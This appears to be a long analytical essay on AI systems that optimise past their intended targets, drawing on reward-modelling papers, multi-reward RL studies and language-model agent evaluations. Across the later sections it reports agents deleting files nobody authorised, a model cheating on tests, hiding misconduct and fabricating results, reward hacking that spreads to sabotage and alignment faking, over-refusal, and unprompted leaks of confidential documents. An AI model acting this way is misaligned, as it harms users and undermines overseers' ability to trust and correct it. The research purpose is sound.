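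Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct the failure in *CoinRun* without giving the agent any reward in the new levels. Their standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, but a script that always moved right got it in 55.50%, so the agent was mostly running into the coin by accident. The team's proprietary algorithm, ACE, compared the training data with unlabelled images from 50 test levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one image for each. After 100,000 more training steps on the test levels with the coin function, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. An agent that maximised the average of the two functions, which required no human choice, got it 65.42% of the time.

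The improvement is real, but the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and these percentages don't distinguish levels where it ignored the coin from levels where it died. Unlike the standard agent, it also had extra practice in the test levels. Having a human choose among the candidate goals helps only if the intended goal is one of them. That is easy to arrange in a game with one obvious correlate, but the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with many correlates.

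### Means taken as ends

The agent in the keys experiment treated a means as an end even though its reward was correct. A reward model can make the same mistake, and a policy that maximises the model's score will then inherit the error. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how this happens in a three-state example. The table gives each state's true reward and its learned reward for ε = 0.1 and M = 2.

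| State | True reward per step | If the agent moves | If the agent stays | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | It reaches the means with probability ε | It remains there | 0 |
| Means | −1 | It reaches the goal | It remains there | 0.833 |
| Goal | M | It returns to the common state | It returns to the common state | 1.917 |

The best policy always moves. A round trip takes an average of 1/ε steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the goal, and earns M − 1 in total. Its average reward per step is therefore

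$$r_* = \frac{M-1}{1/\varepsilon + 2} = \frac{\varepsilon(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.1 and M = 2, a round takes twelve steps and earns one point, or about 0.083 per step.

Suppose that a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of single steps that start in the same state, and that people judge a step partly by where it leads. Let V(s) be the value of future rewards from state s under the best policy. The reward at the starting state cancels, so a person prefers a step ending in s₁ to one ending in s₂ with probability σ(V(s₁) − V(s₂)), where σ is the logistic function. But a standard learning method treats the choices as depending only on the rewards of the states people see, so it fits σ(r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₂)) to the same choices, where r̂ is the learned reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, r̂ equals V up to a constant.

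This explains the last column. Being at the means instead of in the common state saves an average wait of ten steps, each worth 0.083, so the means gets a learned reward of 0.833. An agent that stays there collects 0.833 every step, while the full round collects 0.833 and 1.917 in twelve steps, about 0.229 per step. The best policy for the learned reward therefore goes to the means and stays there. Its true average reward is −1, the worst possible.

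This failure occurs only if the goal is valuable enough, which requires M to exceed (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), or about 1.12 when ε = 0.1. At M = 1.05, the policy would earn a learned reward of 0.042 per step by staying at the means and 0.091 by completing the full round, so it would do what people want.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a slight confusion of reward with value can make the policy fail. Suppose the learned reward is (1 − β)r + βV, where r is the true reward, V is value, and β measures how far reward is confused with value. For any fixed β above zero, the policy fails if M is large enough and ε small enough. Their proof uses M > 9/β² and ε < β/3, which for β = 0.1 means a goal worth more than 900 points. In the small example with M = 2 and ε = 0.1, the policy fails only if β exceeds about 0.64, so slight confusion would do no harm there.

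The danger is greatest when an agent can stay at a means indefinitely but can rarely revisit the goal. Marklund and colleagues cite an agent that other researchers trained with a learned reward on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder to fetch a key and finish the level, which ended the game. Instead, it stayed on the top rung, where it kept earning learned reward. Marklund and colleagues expect that real learned rewards will seldom fit their exact definition of confusion, so the theorem shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how common it is.

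Designers can make the same mistake by hand. In an older experiment, an agent steering a bicycle earned reward for moving closer to its destination, and it learned to circle the destination forever. The robot in the ten-step corridor couldn't gain reward by moving back and forth, because each step back lost it as much as a step forward had earned.

The policy in the three-state example over-pursues the means and under-pursues the goal, relative to what the designers intended. The learned reward is positive for both outcomes, so they belong in the top left and top right cells. The policy is optimal under the training reward, so this mechanism needs a faulty reward, whereas the agent that hoarded keys had a correct one. Training on more varied levels might stop the hoarding, but more training on the learned reward would only make an agent better at staying on the ladder.

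### Outcomes the reward leaves out

A reward can be right about every outcome it mentions and still cause neglect. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* considers a world in which people value L attributes but the reward covers only J of them, with J smaller than L. The model assumes the following:

- People's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute, and the reward is continuous and rises with every attribute it covers.
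- A shared resource limits which states are possible, and raising any attribute uses some of it.
- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The optimiser can trade attributes freely within the limit and eventually pushes the reward as high as it can go.

If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute that the reward omits must be at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resource to raise one that the reward covers, and score higher. This holds even though the reward doesn't penalise the omitted attributes.

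How much harm this does depends on the utility function. Suppose a recommendation system's reward is revenue x, but the system also affects community well-being y, and x + y can be at most 10. The table compares two possible utility functions as the system trades well-being for revenue. Each extra unit of an attribute adds half as much utility as the previous one under the first function, while every unit adds the same amount under the second.

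| Revenue x | Well-being y | Utility −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ | Utility x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −0.06 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | −1.00 | 10 |
| 15 | −5 | −32 | 10 |
| 20 | −10 | −1,024 | 10 |

Under the first function, the final loss depends on how low well-being can go. If it cannot fall below zero, utility ends at about −1, but if it can fall to −10, utility ends at −1,024. Under the second function, the trade leaves people no worse off, because each unit of revenue makes up for a unit of lost well-being.

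The main theorem generalises this contrast. Optimising any incomplete reward eventually lowers utility to any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds exactly when, for every utility level, the possible states with at least that utility form a compact set. Roughly, compactness means that moving too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The first utility function satisfies this condition, but the second doesn't, because the system can keep swapping well-being for revenue forever without making anyone worse off.

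*Consequences of Misaligned AI* also simulates a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. When the reward covered revenue and engagement, utility rose at first and then fell. Utility eventually dropped below its starting level whichever two attributes the reward covered.

The assumptions exclude many practical cases. The conference's summary of the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* mentions a concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings. A KL penalty can make a policy stop before it exhausts the resource. An omitted outcome may also not compete with any other, like the greetings in the three-feature model. And the theorem covers only rewards that always increase with more of an attribute. If the recommendation system's reward peaked at a revenue of seven, using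 more than seven units of the resource would not increase the reward, although nothing in the reward would make the system preserve the other three.

One remedy is to hold the omitted attributes at their current levels, so that revenue can rise only if nothing else people value is reduced. Designers would have to know which attributes to protect, which is hard when they left them out by oversight. Another remedy is to revise the reward regularly so that it covers whatever people currently care about most. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* proves that this produces improvements if each revision comes before the system has changed things too much and the system doesn't waste resources.

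The policy pursues rewarded attributes more than the designers intended (the top left cell) and unrewarded attributes less than they intended (the bottom right cell). It matches the training reward, but the reward omits things the designers want, even if they want everything it includes.

### Rewards that training teaches at different speeds

Developers often add several rewards together, such as one point for a correct answer and one for the right format. The policy may learn the two at very different speeds. In the three-feature model, if a feature appears with probability p and earns w points, the expected reward rises at a rate of wp(1 − p) as the feature's strength increases. If half of all answers have the right format but only 1% are correct, training that follows this slope initially strengthens formatting about 25 times as fast as correctness.

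Small samples make the gap worse. In a common algorithm called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. With four answers per group and a 1% chance that each is correct, about 96% of groups contain no correct answer. The model learns nothing about correctness from those groups, but most of them contain both well and badly formatted answers, so training still reinforces good formatting.

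GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group. If developers do this separately for each reward, formatting still has an influence of √(p(1 − p)), or 0.22, when p is 95%. Without the division, its influence would be p(1 − p), or only 0.05. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, argue that nearly mastered rewards can therefore continue to influence training at the expense of harder ones.

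For example, suppose three answers in a group have the right format but are wrong, and a fourth is correct but badly formatted. Each answer scores one point in total, so training favours none of them. Standardising the two rewards separately doesn't help, because the fourth answer gets +1.73 for correctness and −1.73 for format, which cancel out. Wang and colleagues multiply each reward's contribution by the fraction of its range not yet earned, raised to a power. With a power of one, if format scores average 95% across the batch and correctness scores 20%, the fourth answer gets 0.8 × 1.73 − 0.05 × 1.73, or about 1.30, and training reinforces it.

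Another solution is to give points for format only when the answer is correct. The fourth answer then scores one and the others zero. Liu, Dong and colleagues (*GDPO*, 2026) recommend conditional rewards like this because, in their experience, a model often maximises a much easier reward whatever weights the developers choose. They report that the objective they wanted to prioritise improved more with conditional rewards than with a larger weight.

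Wang and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that they trained to be correct and brief. They compared their method with several others, including GRPO, GDPO and SAW. GDPO, developed by Liu and colleagues, standardises each reward separately. *SAW* (2026) weights each reward by its coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean). The averages below cover four mathematics benchmarks, including AIME24, a set of difficult competition problems.

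| Training | Average accuracy | AIME24 accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 50.0% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 8.3% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 22.2% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 25.6% | 855 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 49.9% | 28.3% | 856 |

Hard problems require long reasoning, so some loss of accuracy could reflect a trade-off for brevity that the combined reward favours. But the models trained with SAW and with Wang and colleagues' method wrote answers about as long as GRPO's and were 14 to 17 percentage points more accurate, so brevity alone doesn't explain GRPO's result. All the trained models did worse on AIME24 than the original model, and the team used only a few training runs per method. In separate single-run comparisons with GDPO, their method was more accurate in 12 of 15 cases, but in ten cases a larger share of its answers exceeded the length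 limit.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training an agent, describes a similar pattern. The developers added points for valid actions, low cost, avoiding redundant steps and grounding answers in the agent's tool results. They warn that a model can earn these points more easily than find the right answer, and they compare this with a case in which the format reward rose while accuracy stayed flat. This is useful evidence from one project, but it is not a controlled test of which reward a model learns first.

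Policies don't always learn the easier reward better. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to use software tools, with a format reward of zero or one and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. When they stopped dividing by the standard deviation, correctness improved as much as it did under GDPO, but the format reward failed to converge. The correctness reward may have dominated because of its wider range.

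The position of the relevant text also matters. Training usually spreads credit evenly over all the tokens in an answer, so when a reward depends on only a few tokens, those tokens get a small share of its learning signal. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) finds this effect is clearest for the format reward in tool use, which depends only on the tags around each part of the answer. Its method directs each reward's signal to the tokens that determine it, and had the best average performance on three tasks with all six models tested. The method it improved on differed only in spreading credit evenly, so this is good evidence that how credit is distributed affects learning.

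The evidence about noise is weaker. *SAW* attributes part of the problem to noise from nearly mastered rewards, which disturbs updates for the rewards the model is still learning. Its good results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since reweighting also changes how much each reward counts. They also don't establish that models learn low-noise rewards first. Noise can also make the remedies less reliable. Wang and colleagues' method measures how far a reward is from its maximum, so a corrupted reward that can never reach its maximum will keep its weight as if the model had not yet learned it.

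Uneven learning mainly makes a model under-pursue rewarded outcomes, which is the top right cell. If the model also pursues the easy outcome beyond the intended amount, for example by making answers too short, that case belongs in the top left. A model can under-pursue an outcome even when the reward is correct. Suppose designers choose the right weights for examples and caveats but stop training when examples have reached a strength of 1 and caveats only 0.2. The assistant then under-pursues caveats relative to both the full training objective and the designers' intention. More training would close the gap if learning one behaviour didn't affect the other. But if pursuing the easy reward has made the harder behaviour rarer, as a push for brevity can do to long reasoning, the model will produce fewer of the answers it needs to learn from.

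## What do language models and agents show?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers wrote the rewards or could inspect them, so they could often trace a departure to its cause. Outside testers seldom know which rewards trained a commercial language model, so several mechanisms may explain the same excess optimisation.

### Stopping at enough

The test most like the water tank comes from Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*. They wanted to know whether language models stop when they have enough, and wrote four simple tasks to find out:

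- In the sustainability task, the model harvests potatoes. The more it leaves in the ground, the more grow back, up to a cap, and it should keep its harvest steady.
- With one bounded target, the model keeps a level inside a simulated body close to a set value while random events push the level up and down.
- With two bounded targets, it looks after two such levels, which don't affect each other.
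- With two unbounded objectives, it divides up to ten units per step between two running totals. More is always better, but each further unit added to a total earns less than the one before.

In the tasks with targets, supplies are unlimited, and the model can raise a level but not lower it. If a level is too high, the model should add nothing and wait.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times on each task, with 100 steps per run. After every step, the prompt gave the new state and a score for the last action. The scores did not change the model's weights. The experiment therefore compares behaviour with the scoring in the prompt, which matched what the experimenters wanted. Any link to the rewards that originally trained the two models is an inference.

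Both models mostly succeeded with one level. With two, they often did well at first and then kept adding to one level long after it had passed its target. With two unbounded totals, they often ended up putting all ten units into one. Telling the models in the prompt that balance is rewarded helped considerably but did not end the failures. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that some runs went well to the end, but those that went wrong usually did not recover. The context windows were far from full, so the models had not run out of room for their instructions.

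The table shows five of the failed runs. A and B are the two levels or totals.

| Task | Model | What went wrong | State after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bounded targets | GPT-4o mini | From step 31, servings of B grow by five at a time | A 3 above target, B 10,978 above |
| Two bounded targets | GPT-4o mini | From step 42, it keeps adding to B when B is already too high | A 5 above target, B 227 above |
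| Two bounded targets | GPT-4o mini | From step 67, it keeps adding five units to B | A 3 above target, B 131 above |
| Two unbounded totals | Claude 3.5 Haiku | From step 11, all ten units go to A | A 1,076, B 154 |
| Two unbounded totals, with the hint about balance | GPT-4o mini | From step 6, all ten units go to B | A 125, B 1,105 |

The two models made opposite errors on the sustainability task. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, which slowed regrowth, though it never emptied the field. GPT-4o mini let the stock build up and then took too little. Late in one run, it cycled through harvests of two, three and four potatoes, although the prompt had asked for a steady harvest. The stock returned to 20 after every step, so the model could have taken four each time without shrinking it. A model that simply fell back on maximising would have taken more.

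Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish no failure rates. They describe failures as frequent with two targets and rare with one, and refer readers to the raw logs for totals. Pihlakas and colleagues explain that averages would mislead, because runs go wrong at different steps, and a run that overdoes one target would cancel out a run that overdoes the other. That is a good reason not to average the levels, but one can still count the failed runs. With ten runs per model, the count would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If five of ten failed, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 81%.

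### Maximising, or repeating a pattern

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model under uncertainty may revert to what they call the default assumption of reinforcement learning, that more is always better. They also suspect that developers add up separate rewards linearly. If a unit of A always counts the same as a unit of B, ten units of A are worth as much as five of each, and a model loses nothing by ignoring B. The scores in the prompt did penalise ignoring B. If each total's score followed its logarithm, another unit of B would have been worth seven times as much as another unit of A by the end of Claude 3.5 Haiku's run.

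They also propose a rival explanation, *self-imitation*, in which the model's own past actions fill more and more of the prompt and the model continues their pattern instead of responding to the current state.

Several details of the failed runs favour self-imitation as the explanation. In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini's servings of B rose from 15 to 20, 25, 30 and 35, reaching 325 by step 99. Supplies were unlimited, so a model trying to get as much B as possible could have asked for a million units at once. In the second run in the table, the servings of B from step 91 to step 98 were 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, while B was already more than 200 units above its target. A model maximising B would have had no reason to shrink its servings, and a model aiming for the target would have added no B at all.

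The most extreme run did not neglect A either. Wherever the paper prints two consecutive steps after the runaway begins, GPT-4o mini adds to A if A is below its target and otherwise adds to B. After step 99, A was six units short, and at step 100 the model added exactly six units to A and none to B. This rule works well for A but fails for B, because the model always adds to one of the levels, even when both have enough. Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider the possibility that models have difficulty doing nothing, though both models could do nothing when they had only one level to manage.

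With the two unbounded totals, the final state can't show whether a model is maximising one total or continuing a trend. Claude 3.5 Haiku's split of the ten units moved one unit at a time from 5 and 5 to 10 and 0. Because the number of units is fixed, a model that continues any steady trend, in either direction, must end up giving everything to one total, as a single-minded maximiser would.

Independent evidence also suggests that language models copy their own histories. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, filled prompts with repeated actions and recorded what Google's Gemma2 models did next. The version with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent action up to 96% of the time, even when its reward was low, but the 27-billion version did so only 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues think models acquire this habit while learning to predict text,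 and found that reinforcement learning weakened it. If the same habit explains the failures in BioBlue, reinforcement learning did not cause them, and larger models should be less prone to them.

Self-imitation does not fully explain how a run starts to go wrong, since a model that has been balancing two levels has a balanced history to copy. A chance sequence of two or three rising servings might be enough to start the drift. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that long, repetitive tasks may shift a model's internal state, somewhat as stress or boredom affects people. Pihlakas and colleagues quote an abstract in which researchers at Anthropic report that internal activity representing desperation helps cause a model to cheat after repeatedly failing software tests. This supports the idea only indirectly, because overfilling a level after forty successful steps is different from cheating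 after failure.

*Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (Pihlakas, 2025) proposes experiments that could separate these explanations. In the existing tasks, the current state contains all the information needed to choose the best action, so an experimenter could delete the history of earlier actions. If the failures disappeared, self-imitation would be the likely cause. An experimenter could also insert a runaway sequence into the history of a healthy run and check whether the model continues it. Pihlakas notes that the current state could complicate the first test, because a model given a value of B far above its target might infer that someone has been raising it and carry on, even without the history.

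Models can also fail at long tasks for reasons unrelated to excess optimisation. Pihlakas and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a simulation in which models run a vending machine. Every model tested had some runs that failed because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in irrelevant loops. Late failure by itself therefore doesn't indicate maximising, and BioBlue's evidence for maximising is the particular form the failures took.

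Units of B above its target are unrewarded under the prompt's scoring and over-pursued, so they belong in the bottom left cell of the four-cell table. The total abandoned in the last task is rewarded and under-pursued, so it belongs in the top right. These placements use the prompt's scores in place of a training reward. Pihlakas reports that the scores turned negative and the model ignored them, which confirms that the model departed from the task but doesn't show what its developers had rewarded. Pihlakas and Kuriakose leave open whether the failures reflect inner misalignment, outer misalignment or a lack of ability.

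### Trying too few options

A language model can also pursue a good outcome too little. Schmied and colleagues gave the Gemma2 models a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which the model chooses among buttons with unknown average payoffs and has 50 presses to earn as much as it can. It needs to try enough buttons to find a good one, and then press that one often.

With ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40% of them on average and the two larger models 65%. With twenty, even the largest tried only 45%. Within about ten presses, the models settled on the best button they had found, which Schmied and colleagues call "greedy" behaviour. Pihlakas and colleagues consider this kind of greed unrelated to the runaway behaviour in BioBlue, because the greedy models play safe and don't explore.

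The models' reasoning was better than their choices. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to work through a standard method that scores each button by its average payoff so far, plus a bonus that shrinks each time the model presses it. A button the model has never tried gets the largest bonus. The model correctly worked out which button the method recommended in 87% of cases. In those cases, however, it pressed the recommended button only 21% of the time and the best button it had already tried 58% of the time.

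Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models on the payoffs, so the training reward is public, unlike in BioBlue. The reward was the payoff, minus five points if the answer named no valid button, and the full training objective added a KL penalty. The smallest model tried fewer buttons after 10,000 updates than before training, but more after 20,000, and by 30,000 the share of buttons it tried had risen by 12%. Stopping at 10,000 updates would have suggested that reinforcement learning narrows exploration. Giving the model an extra point for each new button it tried raised the share further, from 50% to 70%.

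Before this training, the models did worse than the task called for, but they weren't departing from any reward they had been trained on, because nobody had trained them on these payoffs. After it, they still earned less than a good bandit algorithm would, so they under-pursued a rewarded outcome, which is the top right cell. It is less clear how far they fell short of the full objective, which includes a KL penalty. The penalty pulls the policy towards a starting model that explores too little, so the best policy under the full objective may also explore less than the payoffs alone would justify. The models also had only 50 presses, which Schmied and colleagues consider too few for twenty buttons.

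### Doing more than the user asked

Developers now sell *agents*, language models that can run commands, edit files and use the internet on a person's behalf. Suppose a user asks one to tidy a folder containing junk files, project files and an old backup with the only copy of some production passwords. The agent deletes the junk, as the user wanted, but also deletes the backup. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call an action like deleting the backup *overeager*, meaning that the user did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and that it either changes something or reads sensitive data.

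Qu and colleagues wrote 500 harmless tasks that an agent can finish without overstepping, and ran about 7,500 trials with four agent products and six underlying models. To check that each task could distinguish careful agents from reckless ones, they first ran scripted cautious, moderate and overeager agents on it, and kept it only if the overeager script crossed boundaries that the cautious one respected.

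How often agents overstepped depended heavily on the product. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products, even though its weights were the same in each. We therefore can't infer from a rate measured in one product how strongly training made the model pursue finished tasks. Training still makes a difference, because models in the same product differed by up to 15.9 percentage points.

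The wording of the request also mattered. In a set of paired tasks, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt listed what it was allowed to touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of the tasks without the list. The reported p-value of 0.00024 is what the test would give if 13 tasks changed for the worse and none for the better, which would imply about 76 pairs. The effect is clear, though its exact size is uncertain. It shows that this agent could respect a limit stated in the prompt. When the limits were unstated, the agent may have misjudged them, or recognised them and given them too little weight. Qu and colleagues favour the first explanation, but the deleted files are consistent with both.

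Relative to the user's intention, the agent over-pursues a clean folder and under-pursues the safety of everything else in it. It is harder to decide which row of the table each outcome belongs in, because the training rewards are not public. If training rewarded only finished tasks, the clean folder belongs in the top left cell and the neglected backup in the bottom right. But the developers may have penalised destructive actions in training, and the agent may have failed to apply what it learned to this folder. The backup would then be a rewarded outcome that the agent neglects, and the fault would lie in how the policy generalised. Qu and colleagues treat overeager action as separate from reward hacking because their tasks contain no score to exploit, though the reward used in training could still have been flawed.

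Outside tests, agents have destroyed companies' production data and broken into other organisations' systems.

Developers see similar behaviour in their own tests. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic found in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 was sometimes too eager when writing code or operating a computer's graphical interface, and took risky actions without asking permission. *Claude Opus 4.6*, an outside digest of Anthropic's findings, puts the rate of destructive actions on production systems at 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for the later Claude Mythos Preview. Both figures are second-hand and come from tests that try to provoke the behaviour. In Anthropic's monitoring, Mythos Preview circumvented restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 outputs, according to the same site's *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. Even if these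 numbers are accurate, a lower rate could come from a better reward, from more varied training or from a model that recognises tests more often.

### Cheating on tests

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, usually reports a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates, depending on how it scored the tasks on which the model cheated.

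| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests in one task and extracted the code behind the expected answer in another. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had run on the same software. It considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

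METR saw the model break the rules of a task. This was not reward hacking in the narrow sense used here, because METR was not training the model. If OpenAI's training tasks had similar loopholes, GPT-5.6 Sol may have learned to use them because doing so was rewarded. In that case, it over-pursues passing tests, which was rewarded, and under-pursues following the rules, which was not. But OpenAI's graders may have caught and penalised such tricks, in which case the cheating also departs from the training reward. A fitness-seeker, a model with a narrow habit of looking for hidden tests and a model that misunderstood the rules could all produce the same observed behaviour. METR adds that the rate of cheating may depend partly on the wording of its own prompts and instructions.

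According to METR, OpenAI avoids training against the model's written reasoning so as not to teach it to hide its intentions. The model nevertheless hid some misconduct, and OpenAI's own incident reports include attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, OpenAI also acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", as quoted by R&D World.

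METR finds it reassuring that these problems were easy to see, because OpenAI's monitoring would then probably also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. By the same reasoning, a future model with far fewer visible problems could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell whether such a model behaves well or just hides its misconduct better. METR carried out the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account, though METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

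### Does rewarded cheating lead to other misconduct?

A model rewarded for cheating on some tasks might cheat only on similar tasks, or it might become less trustworthy in general. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in invented documents or in a prompt. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its models.

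The model learned to cheat, as the team expected. It also began to misbehave in ways training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users, pretending to share its developers' aims and trying to sabotage code. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts restored good behaviour in chat-style tests, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

This comes closest to a controlled test of all the language model evidence here, because the team knew the training reward. The cheating was rewarded but wasn't what the designers wanted, so it belongs in the top left cell. The sabotage was unrewarded and nobody wanted it, so it belongs in the bottom left cell, and unbiased excess alone can't explain it.

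A correlation between behaviours could explain the sabotage, just as it explained why a chat assistant trained to give more examples also gave more greetings. Pretraining data contains a lot of text in which people who cheat also lie and do damage. Training that makes cheating more likely may therefore make the model act like such people in other ways.

One of the team's remedies supports this explanation. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, it still learned to cheat, but most of the other misconduct went away. The reward was the same and the model still earned it by cheating, so the reward alone cannot have caused the misconduct to spread. Permission changed the kind of behaviour that cheating was associated with, because using a permitted shortcut is not dishonest.

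Cheating does not always spread to other behaviour. The version of Claude that Qi and colleagues trained on bad environments cheated on graded tasks but did no worse on unrelated alignment tests. The two studies used different training set-ups, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered. Given both results, it is risky either to infer general misconduct from observed cheating or to rule it out. METR's count of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts is therefore not enough to predict how the model would behave where there is no test to pass.

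### Refusing too much

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, but a model can refuse too many. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful. If it refuses those ten and 2% of the harmless ones, it refuses about 30 requests, two-thirds of them harmless. Anthropic defines *overrefusal* as refusing requests that, on balance, are unlikely to cause harm.

A model that refuses many harmless requests may still be maximising its reward. Suppose it scores one point for answering a harmless request, loses nine for answering a harmful one, and scores zero for refusing. If it thinks a request has probability p of being harmful, it should refuse when 9p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 10%. If its estimates are accurate, nearly nine in ten of the requests it refuses just above that threshold will be harmless. Raising the penalty from nine points to nineteen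 lowers the threshold to 5%, so the model refuses more harmless requests. If the designers wanted fewer refusals than this, the fault would be in how they weighted the reward, because the policy is optimal for the reward they chose.

A model can also refuse harmless requests because it relies on a poor cue. If most training questions about poisons came from people with bad intentions, the model may refuse a gardener who asks which plants are toxic to dogs. Adding innocent questions about poison to the training data would help more here than reducing the penalty. The weights developers give to helpfulness and harmlessness would show which explanation applies, but developers rarely publish them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that Anthropic researchers used a linear weighting of the two in 2022, but this doesn't show how the company trains its current models.

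For its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran an automated audit in which a version of Claude Opus 4.5 played users, simulated tools and graded the transcripts. Each model went through about 2,400 investigations. Of the Claude models compared, Opus 4.6 had the lowest overrefusal rate and was the least evasive on controversial topics.

The same audit found that Opus 4.6 also erred in the other direction, on rare occasions giving dangerous help when someone phrased the request in scientific language. A single level of caution would not explain this well, because the model refused some requests in plain language but accepted equivalent technical ones. Making it more cautious overall would bring back unnecessary refusals and might still miss the technical wording. Anthropic also warns that its average scores can't distinguish rare, severe failures from frequent, mild ones.

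Opus 4.6 also sometimes went too far to prevent harm. In simulations where it worked inside a large organisation that was deliberately concealing something serious, such as a poisoned water supply, it occasionally leaked confidential documents to regulators or the press without being asked. It did so slightly more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, although it refused fewer harmless requests than any other Claude model in the comparison. Anthropic describes the leaks as unintended, so the model pursued harm prevention further than Anthropic wanted. How to classify the leaks depends on whether training ever rewarded protecting the public at an employer's expense, which the published results don't show. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties.

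## Is optimising past the intended target inner misalignment?

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Opus 4.6's leaks were inner or outer misalignment, because the training rewards are not public. On the farm we can choose the reward, so we can keep the behaviour fixed and see what happens to the label. Suppose the farm replaces its tank with a reservoir, and the designers still want ten units of water in it each morning. After the new main opens, the controller puts in 100. It might have trained on any of three rewards:

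- The *unlimited reward*, x, gives a point for every unit.
- The *capped reward*, the smaller of x and 10, gives a point for each of the first ten units and nothing for the rest.
- The *peaked reward*, minus the distance between x and 10, deducts a point for every unit above or below ten.

### One flood and three rewards

The table gives the verdict under Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition, Ngo's four behavioural outcomes, and Ngo's classification by cause. The classification by cause has two columns because its verdict depends on how much water the controller could draw in training.

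| Reward | Score at 10 | Score at 100 | 2019 definition | By behaviour | By cause, at most 10 units in training | By cause, up to 100 units in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 10 | 100 | Outer | Outer | Inner | Outer |
| Capped | 10 | 10 | Outer and inner | Outer | Inner | Outer |
| Peaked | 0 | −90 | Inner | Inner | Inner | Inner |

The 2019 column assumes that the controller runs its own search and that its objective is to get as much water as possible. With the unlimited reward, that objective is the same as the reward, so the only gap is between the reward and what the designers wanted. With the peaked reward, the reward matches what the designers wanted, but the controller's objective doesn't match the reward.

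The capped reward produces both gaps. It is faulty because it deducts nothing for a flood. The controller's objective also differs from the reward, because the objective ranks 100 units above ten and the reward scores them equally. The flood doesn't reveal this second gap, since 100 units earns full marks, but a gamble would. Suppose the controller can use a reliable valve that always delivers ten units, or an unreliable one that delivers thirty units half the time and nothing otherwise. The unreliable valve averages fifteen units but only five points. A controller that maximises average water delivered picks the unreliable valve and gives up half its average reward.

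Ngo's behavioural test compares only the scores. Filling the reservoir to 100 units is competent, undesirable and highly rewarded under the capped formula, so he would call it an outer failure, and this label would not capture any preference the controller has for water. Under the 2019 definition, the float-and-rule controller would also have no inner alignment gap, because it has no mesa-objective.

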